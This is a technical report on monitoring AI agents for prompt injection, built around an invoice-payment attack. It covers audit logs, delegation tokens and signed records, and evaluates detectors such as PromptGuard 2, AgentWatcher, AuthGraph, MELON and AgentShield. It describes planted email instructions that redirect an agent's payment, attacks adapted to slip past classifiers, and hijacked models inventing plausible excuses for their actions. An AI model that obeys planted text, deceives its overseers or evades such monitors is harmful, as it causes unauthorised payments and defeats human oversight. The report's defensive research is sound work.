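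Companies already monitor staff for insider threats, meaning harm done by people with legitimate access. In SC Media's *The next insider threat doesn’t have a pulse*, Dor Sarig argues that these threats are manageable because each person has one identity, works at human speed, has a career to lose and follows regular patterns, and that none of this is true of agents. Sarig co-founded Pillar Security, which has a commercial interest in the problem. His claim that agents lack regular patterns is too strong, since he also recommends learning each agent's normal behaviour and stopping the agent when it deviates.

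Signals based on an account's behavior carry over best. Valenzuela says that an agent that suddenly requests a whole database, contacts a new destination or changes its usual sequence of calls shows the same signs as a compromised human account. At the invoice company, an orchestrator that started reading mail from years ago or a finance sub-agent that made forty payments in an hour would deserve attention, as would a person who did the same.

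However, an agent's normal behaviour can change for harmless reasons. Surapani and colleagues note that a new tool or a revised tool description can expand what an agent can do without any change to its code. The company would need to update its baseline for normal behaviour after such changes. Otherwise, it would raise false alarms or learn to ignore real ones.

An agent has no debts, grievances or personal stress, and no fear of dismissal, so signals based on a person's life do not apply to it. Asking it to explain itself is also less useful than interviewing an employee. Dziemian and colleagues warn that a hijacked model may invent a plausible reason for what it did, and Sarig observes that an agent's apology is only generated text.

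Working hours are a weak signal because many agents run day and night. Valenzuela still recommends recording when an agent is usually active, which makes sense for one that runs on a schedule or only when an office worker uses it. For an agent that answers requests at any hour, a payment that follows no request is a much stronger signal than a payment made at 3 a.m.

An account name is less informative for an agent than for a person. Sarig reports that agents often run on shared or personal accounts, and Valenzuela cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which only 21% of organisations kept a real-time inventory of their agents. Without such an inventory, a company may see unusual activity but be unable to tell which agent or person was responsible.

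The invoice attack shows why the old signals are not enough. The orchestrator reads four emails and sends one task, and the finance sub-agent makes one payment to a known supplier. The access, volume and destination are all normal. Valenzuela describes the logs after an injection as spotless, which is true if they record only that valid accounts made permitted calls. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that monitoring designed around actions people initiate may not be enough for long workflows with several sub-agents.

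The new signals therefore have to trace an action to its origin by recording which text the agent had read before it acted and whose request each handover served. The morning payment then stands out because the user had asked only for a summary, whereas the user did order the identical payment in the afternoon.

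## Recording what agents did and on whose authority

To find where a payment originated, the invoice company needs traces and delegation records. A trace lists, in order, an agent's tool calls, arguments and results in one session. A delegation record is evidence of who handed which task to whom, with what scope and on whose authority.

Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably met all three conditions.

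### What to log

At a minimum, the company's log should contain:

- the user's request, word for word;
- every text that entered the context, with its source;
- each tool call, with its arguments and result;
- each refused call, with the rule that blocked it;
- each approval, with the approver's name and the question the approver saw;
- for each handover, the sender, receiver, task, scope and expiry time.

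*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) recommends much the same contents. Its records also separate the call the model proposed from the call the software executed, and include the versions of the agent and its tools that were running. Refused calls are easy to leave out because they have no effect, but the log may hold the only evidence that the agent attempted them. A refused payment, for example, never reaches the bank.

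*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording the address, author, age and hash of each retrieved document. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and it changes if anyone alters the text. The paper also recommends recording each tool result's position in the context, because a model is more likely to follow text near the end. Notes in an agent's memory need the same details. A note planted in March may have no effect until June, so the company has to keep its logs at least as long as the agent keeps its notes.

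Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's written reasoning because it varies between models, it raises privacy concerns, and the model's provider may forbid customers to log it.

A log is much easier to search when its entries are divided into separate fields. In a simulated attack, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the safety check on a destructive command. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just the relevant entry. They designed the scenario and the queries, and the ordinary log was very basic, so the result does not show that their system is better than commercial logging products. Their full system added about 48 millionths of a second per entry, which is negligible compared with the time a call to a mail server takes.

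### One payment in three log entries

The table shows the morning attack as a full log would record it, with a payment of €4,800 to a dishonest supplier, C.

| Field | Entry 101 | Entry 107 | Entry 109 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 09:02:10 | 09:02:31 | 09:02:34 |
| Sender | User | Orchestrator | Finance sub-agent |
| Receiver | Orchestrator | Finance sub-agent | Payment tool |
| Task or call | Summarise this week's invoices | Pay supplier C €4,800 | Pay €4,800 to supplier C's account in the ledger |
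| Scope | Read the inbox | Make one payment | Make any payment from the company's account |
| Expiry | 10:02 | None | Midnight |
| Earlier entry it serves | None | 101 | 107 |
| Text in the context | User's message | User's message; four emails, each with sender and hash | Task from entry 107; ledger entry for supplier C |
| Approval | User, for reading mail | None | None |
| Result | Session started | Task accepted | Payment made |

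Starting from the payment, an auditor can follow the links from entry 109 to 107 to 101, where the user asked only for a summary. Between entries 101 and 109, the scope grows from reading an inbox to making one payment, and then to making any payment.

If the log lacked the row that links each entry to an earlier one, the auditor couldn't see the attack, because entries 107 and 109 would look like those for the payment the user ordered in the afternoon. Without the row for text in the context, the auditor could still see that the payment exceeded the request, but not that the orchestrator had read four emails first. Even with that row, the log shows only that any of the four emails could have caused the payment, not which one did.

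The harness has to record which request each call serves, because planted text could cause the model to name the wrong one. This is simple when a session contains one request. If the user asks for a summary and then for a payment in the same session, the harness may be unable to determine which request a later call serves. It can at least record every request the user had made before the call.

### Tokens that carry the record

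The finance sub-agent may never see the company's log, but a token can bring the same facts to the point of payment. RFC 8693, a 2020 internet standard for token exchange, provides one way to do this. An agent presents the token it holds to an authorization server and receives another for the next step. Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, explains that the standard defines a field called "act", which identifies who is acting on someone else's behalf, and that one "act" field can contain another. For the afternoon payment, the main fields of the token might look like this:

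```
{
  "sub": "user",
  "scope": "payments:supplier-C",
  "act": {
    "sub": "finance-sub-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
  }
}
```

The token's outer "act" field names the agent now acting for the user, and the inner one names the agent that handed it the task. A server that logs the token with the payment records the whole chain in one entry. However, each handover needs a new token, so the agents cannot pass on work while the authorization server is unreachable.

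The software that checks the token may still ignore most of the chain. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) observes that existing authorization systems usually reduce a chain to one party, typically the latest caller. The finance sub-agent would then appear to be acting on its own authority, and the check would allow the payment because the sub-agent is permitted to pay suppliers.

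With a capability token, a holder can narrow the permission without asking a server. Tallam describes the macaroon, a token to which any holder can add limits but from which nobody can remove them. The issuer computes a tag t₀ from a secret key. Anyone who adds a limit cᵢ, such as "only supplier C", replaces the previous tag with

tᵢ = H(tᵢ₋₁, cᵢ),

where H is a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The next agent receives the list of limits and the latest tag. If it deletes a limit, it cannot compute the tag that belongs to the shorter list, so the server, which knows the secret key, rejects the token. The orchestrator could add a supplier, a maximum amount and an expiry time before it passed the token on.

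A plain macaroon is a bearer token, so anyone who steals a copy can use it. To prevent this, the issuer can bind the token to one workload (a running program) by including the fingerprint of the program's public key. The program then proves with each request that it holds the matching private key. The log can then show which program made the call as well as which token it presented. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying existing OAuth and workload identity standards to agents instead of inventing new ones.

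### How an overreach becomes a refused call

In the morning, the user's request gives the orchestrator S₀ = {(read, inbox)}. The task it sends needs S₁ = {(pay, supplier C)}. Attenuation requires S₁ to be a subset of S₀. It is not, so software that applies the rule refuses the handover. Entry 107 would record the refused payment task, the rule that blocked it and the four emails in the context, and there would be no entry 109. The company would keep its €4,800 and learn of the attack from its log.

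Tallam defines an agent's authority as the intersection of the permissions held along the chain, leaving out any that have expired:

A = C(user) ∩ C(orchestrator) ∩ C(finance sub-agent).

If C(user) covers only what the user has just asked for, the morning payment falls outside A. But applied literally, the formula also blocks the afternoon payment. The user has ordered it and the finance sub-agent may make it, but the orchestrator has no permission to pay anyone, so the intersection is empty. C therefore has to include permissions that a party may pass on as well as those it may use. With a bound token, the orchestrator can pass on a permission it can't use, by forwarding a payment token that works only for the finance sub-agent.

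The finance sub-agent doesn't need a token from the user as long as it can send its own credential straight to the bank. To require a token, the company would have to move the credential into a separate program that makes a payment only when it receives a valid token for that payment. This program would also be the natural place to write the log entry.

### What signed records can prove

An agent that can edit its own log can remove the evidence of an attack. The recorder should therefore run outside the agent, in software that intercepts each tool call, and write to storage the agent cannot change. Bindschaedler and colleagues also include in each entry the hash of the one before it, so an altered entry can be detected because it no longer matches the hash stored in the next.

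Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by editing, deleting and reordering entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The hash links between entries alone exposed every reordering and nine of the ten edits and deletions, but missed changes to the final entry, which has no entry after it. Grouping entries into batches of 100 and computing a hash for each batch exposed those changes too. An operator could still keep two complete versions of the log and show a different one to each investigator. To detect this, the system publishes a hash after each batch on a public blockchain, at a projected cost of $2.30 per 100,000 entries. The researchers consider linked hashes and write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits, and recommend the blockchain for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral record-keeper.

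These methods protect entries already in the log. An attacker who takes over the machine can still add false ones, and a call that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry.

Dalugoda's HDP (Human Delegation Provenance) starts with a signed token that contains the authorizing person's identity, a plain-language description of their request, a session identifier, an expiry time and, optionally, the tools they allowed. Each agent adds a numbered entry, and each new signature covers all the earlier ones, so nobody can change or insert a handover without the signing key. Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session identifier can check the whole chain offline. In the current version, the issuer's key signs every entry, so a valid signature proves that the issuer recorded a handover, but not that a particular agent made it.

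HDP also records the scope without enforcing it. In the invoice attack, the token would contain the request for a summary, and the orchestrator could still add a validly signed entry for the payment. A person or program could find the mismatch, but less easily if the orchestrator described the payment as part of preparing the summary. Dalugoda, whose company Helixar develops HDP, accepts that the protocol cannot detect a genuine entry with a misleading description.

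*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) addresses handovers between organisations. The software that hosts an agent signs a hash of whatever the agent releases, and the agent never holds the signing key. When one company's agent hands a task to another's, both companies sign the handover. A thief who steals only the receiver's key therefore can't invent a task and attribute it to the sender, because a verifier rejects any handover that lacks the sender's signature.

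Liu and Yu tested this with two agents that communicated through A2A and used a tool through MCP. All 30 tasks with two signatures passed verification, and the verifier rejected a false claim made with the receiver's key alone. Tasks took an average of 813 milliseconds, compared with 771 without signatures. The test ran on one computer, so these times exclude public network delays. The sending company must also be online to sign, or the handover fails. For two agents inside the invoice company, the scheme requires only the company's own signature, so it would add little unless one of the agents belonged to someone else.

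Several proposals for common standards have been submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, argue that existing audit systems often capture isolated events without consistently representing delegation or what the user intended. Their draft, revised in September 2026, is still an individual submission with no formal standing. The IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* proposes a working group to define common audit records and ways to pass audit information between systems. Sato (2026), in *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems*, specifies a record of each session and a package of evidence for regulators.

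| Proposal | What a valid record would prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder | Nobody has altered the entries since the system published their hash | Whether the recorder received every action |
| Dalugoda's HDP | The issuer signed this authorization and recorded these handovers | Which agent made each handover, and whether it kept to the scope |
| Liu and Yu's attestation | A company's software released this output, and both companies approved the handover | Whether the output was safe or followed the company's rules |
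| Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft | Nothing by itself, because it describes an architecture for audit records | How reliable a given system's records are |
| Sato's GAR | The session followed Sato's rules for declaring intent and involving a person | Whether the person wanted each action |

None of these records can prove that anyone wanted an authorised action. If a distorted summary misleads the user into ordering payment of a false invoice, the request is genuine, the scope covers the payment, and every signature is valid. The records would correctly show that the user ordered the payment, even though the company paid for goods it never received.

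### Where the trail breaks

Many companies lack much simpler information, such as whether a person or an agent took an action. According to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), 43% of surveyed organisations ran agents on shared or generic service accounts, 31% let agents operate under a person's identity, and some did both; 36% gave agents their own identities. If the finance sub-agent shares an account with the accounts staff, the bank's record of a payment doesn't show whether a person or a program made it. Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human actions* (2026) puts the share of organisations with this problem at 68%.

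*The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports that 28% of organisations can reliably trace their agents' actions "to a human or system" in every environment. Another 46% can do so only in some environments, 9% cannot do so at all, and 16% are unsure. The results come from a survey of 285 IT and security professionals that the Alliance, a non-profit organisation, conducted in September and October 2025. The 28% is the most quoted figure on this gap, but it is quoted as the share of organisations that can trace what their agents do to a human sponsor.

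Strata, an identity company that paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, uses the phrase "human sponsor" with the 28% on its blog. The difference in wording matters because the 28% may include companies that can trace a payment only as far as another program, so the share that can always find the responsible person could be lower. The answers are also respondents' opinions of their own systems, which nobody checked, and Strata sells products that address the problem.

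Even a company with complete records usually can't follow a task once another organisation takes it over. If an outside firm ran the finance sub-agent, the invoice company would have its own request and the firm's reply, but not the log of what happened in between. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose that each log entry include the hash of the corresponding entry in the other company's log, along with a signed statement of the scope. This works only if both companies keep compatible logs and are willing to disclose them after an incident.

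The chain can also pass through a service that uses none of these tokens. On an IETF mailing list, Sweeney (2026) asked Kühlewind and Birkholz for guidance on chains where one handover relies on a browser cookie or an API key (a fixed password for software). Such a credential may identify an account but contain no information about the user's request.

When logs aren't shared, the text itself can sometimes show which agent wrote it. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives each agent a secret key that slightly alters its choice of words. An auditor with the keys can then estimate which agent wrote each passage of a report, even after the names have been removed. The method assumes that every agent cooperates, which an attacker's agent would not. It also can't trace a payment, which contains too little text to carry the pattern.

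Logging everything creates a new risk. The orchestrator's full context includes suppliers' bank details and anything else sent to the inbox, so a thief who reaches the log may gain more than one who hijacks the agent. To limit this risk, Bindschaedler and colleagues keep only hashes and basic details in the permanent log and store the encrypted content separately. Each entry has its own key, so a company can let an auditor read three entries out of a thousand. But the system derives those keys from one key per batch, so anyone who obtains the batch key, for example through a court order, can read the whole batch.

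Removing personal details can also weaken the evidence. A company can remove the user's identity from an HDP token before sending it on, but the recipient then cannot verify the signature. If the invoice company deletes the attacker's email and keeps only the hash, it can later confirm that a copy of the email is genuine, but it cannot recover the sentence that led to the payment.

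## Signals of prompt injection in one agent's activity

A complete log lets the invoice company reconstruct the morning payment, but someone first has to find that session among hundreds of harmless ones. A detector looks for signals, which are features more common in hijacked sessions than in harmless ones. For a single agent, researchers have tested six families of signals, drawn from the text entering the context, the fit between an action and the user's request, the tool calls, a second run of the same step, traps placed among the tools, and the model's internal state.

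An alarm can indicate either an exposure, in which planted text reaches the agent's context whether or not the agent obeys it, or a hijacking, in which the agent carries out the planted instruction. An agent that resists most injections has many exposures for each hijacking, so a detector that flags exposures will often raise alarms about attacks that failed.

Researchers usually test these detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, messaging, travel and office work and plants instructions in the data an agent reads. Many tests used GPT-4o or models of similar age, which are easier to hijack than the newest ones. The results are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for predicting losses.

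### Suspicious text entering the context

The simplest detectors scan text before it reaches the agent's model. Some search for fixed patterns of words. Others are small language models trained on examples of attacks and harmless text, such as Meta's PromptGuard 2, which Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues describe in *LlamaFirewall* (2025). PromptGuard 2 scores each text, and the software can drop any text that scores above a chosen threshold. On a data-centre graphics chip, it checks 512 tokens in about 92 milliseconds.

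On Meta's private English test set, PromptGuard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks (its recall) at a threshold where it flagged 1% of harmless prompts (its false-positive rate). But the test used direct jailbreak attempts, and Meta trained PromptGuard 2 to recognise explicit jailbreak techniques, such as telling a model to disregard its instructions. An attacker can request a payment in an invoice email without using any of these techniques.

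In *AgentShield*, Rassul and Rashid (2026) ran PromptGuard 2 and a classifier from the company ProtectAI on 284 attacks and 177 harmless texts in three languages.

| Classifier | Language | Attacks flagged | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | English | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Kurdish | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Arabic | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| ProtectAI | English | 44.6% | 2.1% |
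| ProtectAI | Kurdish | 97.6% | 97.5% |
| ProtectAI | Arabic | 74.4% | 75.0% |

PromptGuard 2 missed almost all the attacks. ProtectAI flagged harmless Kurdish text as often as Kurdish attacks, so its alarms didn't help tell the two apart, despite its high recall. Rassul and Rashid wrote the attacks themselves and were promoting a rival method, so these classifiers may catch other injections more easily.

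The wording of the attacks probably explains much of the difference between the two tests of PromptGuard 2. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested the pattern-matching part of the author's own open-source tool on 8,276 attacks from three benchmarks he had not used to design it. The pattern matching caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtle indirect injections without such wording.

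Attackers who know how a classifier works can also adapt to it. In a small trial by Munirathinam, one detector caught 19 of 20 attacks before he adapted them and 0 of 20 afterwards. In another, his full set of detectors caught all 20 adapted attacks, but he had adapted them to only one of the detectors, so an attacker who knew about the others might do better.

A company can put an input classifier in front of any model, including one it rents from a provider. But the classifier has no access to the user's request or the agent's next action, so it can classify a payment demand only by its wording.

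Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWatcher*, wait until the agent has proposed an action and then look for the text that influenced it. This also deals with a weakness of input classifiers, which become less accurate as the context grows longer. Their method uses attention weights, numbers inside a language model that determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. Let αⱼ be the average weight that the tokens of the proposed action give to token j of the context. AgentWatcher slides a short window of w tokens along the context and scores each position i:

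S(i) = (1/w) × Σ αⱼ, summed over j = i, …, i + w − 1.

It takes the window with the highest score and adds some text on either side to avoid cutting an instruction in half. After repeating this several times, it gives the selected passages to a second language model, the monitor, along with the user's task, the proposed action and a list of rules. One rule treats text as an injection if it gives the agent instructions that take control away from the original task, and another exempts instructions that the task requires. The monitor briefly explains its verdict and quotes any instruction it classifies as malicious, which makes the alarm easier to check than a score alone.

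On AgentDojo, AgentWatcher reduced the attack success rate from 22% to 1% for one kind of attack and to 0% for another. When there was no attack, the agent completed 71% of its tasks with AgentWatcher and 73% without a detector. PromptGuard left the attack success rate at 13% and cut task completion to 40%. When a model had to summarise long government reports, a direct attack succeeded 86% of the time both without a defence and with PromptGuard, but 6% of the time with AgentWatcher.

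AgentWatcher can miss an attack if the planted text is not among the passages it selects. A high attention weight suggests, but doesn't prove, that a passage influenced the action. AgentWatcher's rules can also let an attack through. Wang and colleagues suggest treating instructions in an email from Alice as harmless when the user has asked the agent to read that email. A similar rule for suppliers' invoices would exempt the dishonest supplier's email.

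An alarm from AgentWatcher doesn't necessarily mean the agent was hijacked, either. In one of its sample outputs, the agent had only looked up a date, but the monitor raised an alarm because the context contained an instruction to send money. The method needs access to attention weights, which a company has only if it runs the model itself. For a closed model, the company can use the attention weights of a separate open model, although these may differ from those of the model that chose the action.

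### Actions that do not serve the request

An injected instruction has to produce an action the user did not ask for, however the attacker words it. Meta's AlignmentCheck, part of the same toolset as PromptGuard 2, looks for that mismatch. It gives a larger model the user's request and the agent's trace, including its written reasoning, and prompts the model to judge whether the agent is still pursuing the user's goal. The prompt includes a few worked examples, so a company does not need to train a new model.

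In a scenario from Chennabasappa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to plan a beach holiday. The agent reads a travel site where an attacker has planted an instruction to collect the user's earlier conversations and send them to an outside server. If PromptGuard 2 misses the instruction, the agent may start summarising the chat history. AlignmentCheck should flag this as unrelated to the holiday and stop the agent before it contacts the server.

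The researchers call AlignmentCheck experimental, although they report that it prevents indirect injections better than earlier approaches. The share of its alarms that are true in ordinary use also depends on how rare attacks are. Its verdict can only be as precise as the user's request. A payment is clearly out of place if the user asked for a summary, but it might be what they want if they said "deal with these invoices". The checking model may also read the attacker's text as part of the trace, so that text could mislead it as well as the agent.

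Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, try to avoid that by working out what the user authorised before any outside text can interfere. In their system, AuthGraph, a planning model sees only the user's request and the list of tools. It writes down the expected tool calls in order and, for each important argument, where the value may come from. A different model turns the agent's trace into a graph of what the agent read, decided and did. The software then compares the graph with the plan in three checks:

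1. Once the agent has finished the planned steps, a program blocks any call to a tool that the plan did not authorise.
2. If an earlier call does not match the next planned step, a model judges whether it is a harmless extra step or a suspicious one.
3. For each important argument, the software searches the permitted source for the value. If it finds no exact match, a model may judge whether the value could have come from there.

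In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to read a conference invitation, book a flight and a hotel, and add the trip to a calendar. An attacker has planted a false flight code and a link in a hotel listing. The agent checks the calendar early, which AuthGraph accepts as a harmless extra step. It then tries to open the attacker's web page, which AuthGraph blocks because the page is unrelated to the booking. Finally, it tries to book the false flight. The plan includes booking a flight but requires the flight code to come from the flight search. This code appears only in the hotel results, so AuthGraph blocks the call.

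With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, AuthGraph reduced the attack success rate from 40% to 1%, while task completion without an attack fell from 79% to 76%. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, it reduced attack success from 39% to 2%. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate rose to 12% without the first of the three checks, 21% without the second and 18% without the third. The last figure suggests that a company should check where a payment's details came from even when it has authorised the payment.

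AuthGraph can't always isolate the plan from the attacker. If a user asks an agent to answer any urgent emails, the planner can't know which replies are needed until the agent has read the inbox. The planner then has to see the emails and extend the plan, using only tools from a list fixed in advance. An attacker can therefore influence the extended plan, but can't add tools that aren't on the list.

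AuthGraph also accepts a false value if it comes from the permitted source. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice, the amount is allowed to come from the invoice, so AuthGraph would accept an inflated amount. It covers only a single agent and does not address attacks that change only the agent's text, such as a misleading summary. It works with closed models as long as the company can intercept their tool calls. It raised the time per task from 5.3 to 9.9 seconds and used about four times as many tokens.

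### Unusual calls and values that travel

Even without a reliable record of the user's request, the company can still check the agent's tool calls for rarely used tools, an odd order, or unusual arguments. It can also check whether values from untrusted text end up in a payment, message or command.

In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, published in May 2026, Zavrak tested what can be learned from such records. The study represents each session as a graph in which every tool call is a point. Lines connect consecutive calls, and a second kind of line connects a call to a later one whose arguments repeat part of the earlier call's response. For example, if an agent reads a file and then emails its contents, a line of the second kind should connect the two calls.

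Zavrak trained several detectors on sessions labelled as attacked or harmless, then tested them on tasks not in the training data. He reports the results as AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen attacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

| What the detector used | Method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names, response lengths and a number computed from the arguments | Graph | 0.640 |
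| Text of the arguments and responses | Graph | 0.917 |
| Text of the arguments and responses | Neural network without a graph | 0.896 |
| Text of the arguments and responses | Decision trees without a graph | 0.975 |

The tools an agent called were therefore only a weak signal of an attack. The text of the calls was far more informative, probably because most attacks in this dataset changed the arguments and responses but not the sequence of tools. At its standard threshold, the best detector caught 92.7% of attacked sessions and flagged 7.1% of harmless ones.

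An easier test would have hidden this difference. When Zavrak let the same tasks appear in both training and testing, the detector without the text scored 0.898 instead of 0.640, because it had partly learned which tools belonged to which task. A company reading a vendor's results should therefore ask whether the vendor tested the detector on tasks that were not in its training data.

Zavrak's detectors were less effective when the attacker had changed little. The detector that used both the text and the graph caught 86.9% of sessions where an attacker altered both arguments and responses, but only 36.8% (21 of 57) where the attacker altered arguments alone. Replacing one account number with another is a change of this kind, and it matters a great deal in a payment even though the text barely differs.

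The lines between calls added little to the score, but this was a weak test of whether tracing values helps. The software searched later arguments only for the start of a response or one of its first five words. It also skipped responses of more than 1,000 characters, which would usually exclude a response containing four invoice emails. AuthGraph's check on arguments is better evidence that tracing values helps, because removing it let 18% of attacks succeed.

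The high scores may also be partly due to the dataset. All the attacked sessions came from one model, glm-4-flash, whereas the harmless ones came from eight, so a detector could partly have learned to recognise one model's style. The attacks altered arguments and falsified responses, which isn't quite the same as planting an instruction for the agent to follow. On a second dataset that included indirect prompt injection, the best detector scored 0.784, catching 61% of attacked sessions and flagging 21% of harmless ones.

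A company can run a detector like this at the gateway between its agents and their tools, without access to the model. The company needs some labelled sessions for training and permission to read what passes through the gateway, which may include private emails. Zavrak's version classifies a session only after it has ended, so it can help an auditor choose which sessions to review but cannot stop a payment during the session.

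### The same step without the user's request

If an agent would take an action even without the user's request, something else in its context probably prompted that action. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by running the model a second time on the same tool outputs, but with a neutral task in place of the user's request and without the agent's earlier actions. It raises an alarm if the two runs produce similar tool calls.

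Let T be the user's task, A the agent's earlier actions and O the tool outputs so far. In a harmless step, the next action depends on T. In a hijacked step, the task makes little difference:

P(next action | T, A, O) ≈ P(next action | O).

This simple comparison had three problems. When the model had no task, it sometimes invented tool calls by imitating the pattern of earlier ones. The researchers therefore gave it a neutral task that normally needs no tools, along with two examples of how to respond, and joined the earlier outputs into a single text.

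The two runs could also reach the attacker's instruction at different times. The normal run might finish the user's task first, while the masked run, which had no such task, went straight to the planted one. MELON therefore keeps all the calls from the masked run in a list H and compares each new call c from the normal run with every call h in the list. It raises an alarm if

sim(c, h) > θ for any h in H,

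where sim measures how similar the two calls are and θ is a threshold. Finally, the runs could describe the same action in different words, so MELON compares the tool calls and ignores the accompanying text.

This design ignores attacks that fail. Suppose a planted instruction leads to a payment call in the masked run, but in the normal run the agent only writes the summary. The calls do not match, so MELON lets the session continue. A detector that raised an alarm at every call in the masked run would interrupt an agent that was resisting the attack.

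On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a version of MELON that also added prompt text to the user's input reduced the attack success rate to 0.32%, and the agent completed 68.72% of its tasks. MELON requires a second run of the model at each step. Rassul and Rashid also cite a false-positive rate of 9.28% for MELON, though they did not test it themselves. Some false alarms probably occur when a user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests. The agent might then make the same call with or without the user's request, so MELON would flag a call the user wanted.

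MELON is weaker against an attack that depends on the user's task. If the user orders a payment and the planted text only changes its amount, the masked run may not make a payment, so there would be no matching call. MELON also cannot detect a misleading summary, because that involves no tool call. But it requires neither training nor access to the model's internals. Zhu and colleagues tested it on two closed OpenAI models and the open model Llama 3.3.

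### Traps no honest task would touch

Network defenders have long planted fake files and passwords that only an intruder would have reason to use. In AgentShield, Rassul and Rashid place similar traps among an agent's tools, adding three fake tools with openly malicious names and five fake credentials, such as an administrator's password. AgentShield raises an alarm if the agent calls one of the fake tools or includes one of the fake credentials in a tool call.

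It also compares arguments with a list of approved values, such as known bank accounts and email domains. Rassul and Rashid count this allowlist as a third layer of traps, but it differs from a fake tool, which an honest agent has no reason to call. An honest agent may well need to pay a new supplier that nobody has added to the list.

The researchers ran 512 attacks against each of four models. AgentShield raised an alarm in 26% to 37% of them. It detected 117 of the 129 attacks that succeeded on GPT-4o-mini (90.7%) and all 125 that succeeded on GPT-5-mini, the two commercial models.

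AgentShield monitors the agent's actions, and an agent that ignores a planted instruction does nothing suspicious. The lower range therefore doesn't mean that AgentShield missed most hijackings. If 129 of 512 attacks succeed, a detector that flags every successful attack and nothing else raises an alarm in only 25% of attempts. AgentShield's share was higher because agents sometimes set off an alarm without completing the attack.

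The paper's figures for successful attacks are inconsistent. Elsewhere, it gives attack success rates of 10.0% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.0% for GPT-5-mini, also from 512 runs each. That would mean about 51 successes instead of 129 for GPT-4o-mini, and none instead of 125 for GPT-5-mini. The paper does not explain the difference, so the 90.7% and 100% figures are tentative until someone repeats the test.

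The allowlist also contributed more to the results than the fake tools did. On GPT-4o-mini, the allowlist fired 120 times and the fake tools 15 times. On GPT-5-mini, the allowlist fired 127 times and the fake tools 59 times. The fake credentials did not fire in the standard tests because the agents never opened the places where the researchers had put them.

AgentShield raised no false alarms in 485 harmless runs with GPT-4o-mini. The researchers calculated that this result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.79%. The runs repeated 97 tasks five times each, so they covered less variety than 485 different tasks would have. The researchers did not measure false alarms on the other three models. In a real company, the rate would depend heavily on how well the company maintained the allowlist.

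Rassul and Rashid also wrote 48 attacks intended to avoid detection and ran them repeatedly in three languages. AgentShield caught all 43 that succeeded against GPT-4o-mini, and none succeeded against GPT-5-mini. It missed 5 of the 17 that succeeded against Llama 3.3 and 2 of the 24 that succeeded against DeepSeek-V3.

Anyone who controls an agent's list of tools can add traps. AgentShield adds less than 50 milliseconds to each call and works with closed models. It is weakest against attacks that use a real tool with approved values, such as paying an invoice from a supplier already in the ledger.

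### Hidden states, attention and written reasoning

The remaining signals come from inside the model. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* used probes on hidden states to identify which role a model assigned to a passage. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a probe can also detect that an agent has just read an injection.

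They took the hidden state h from the point just before the model begins its response. Their probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b),

where w and b are values learned from examples and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. They counted a step as exposed if the latest tool result contained a planted instruction, whether or not the agent then obeyed it.

The August 2026 study covered eight open models, ranging from 2 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion (Kimi-K3). The researchers trained the probes on 8 combinations of attack, working environment and standing instructions, then tested them on 16 combinations in which all three were new. The probes had an AUROC of 0.934 to 0.979, while probes with random weights averaged between 0.46 and 0.59. The results are slightly inflated because the researchers used the test data to choose which layer of each model to report. Even so, a signal this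 strong in all eight models is unlikely to be due to a quirk in how one model was trained.

The signal did not reliably prevent a hijacking. An automated search found attacks that worked against two of the models, and the probes still detected the exposure. The models' hidden states therefore contained information about the attack while the agents carried it out.

To find out why, Dong and colleagues examined the models' written reasoning at 634 steps where the probe had detected an exposure. They found two main kinds of failure. Either the reasoning never mentioned the risk, or it recognised the risk but the agent followed the planted instruction anyway. When the reasoning contained an effective defence, the attack ultimately failed in 92.9% of cases. An auditor can therefore take some reassurance from reasoning that rejects a planted instruction, but should not treat reasoning that doesn't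 mention one as evidence that nothing was planted.

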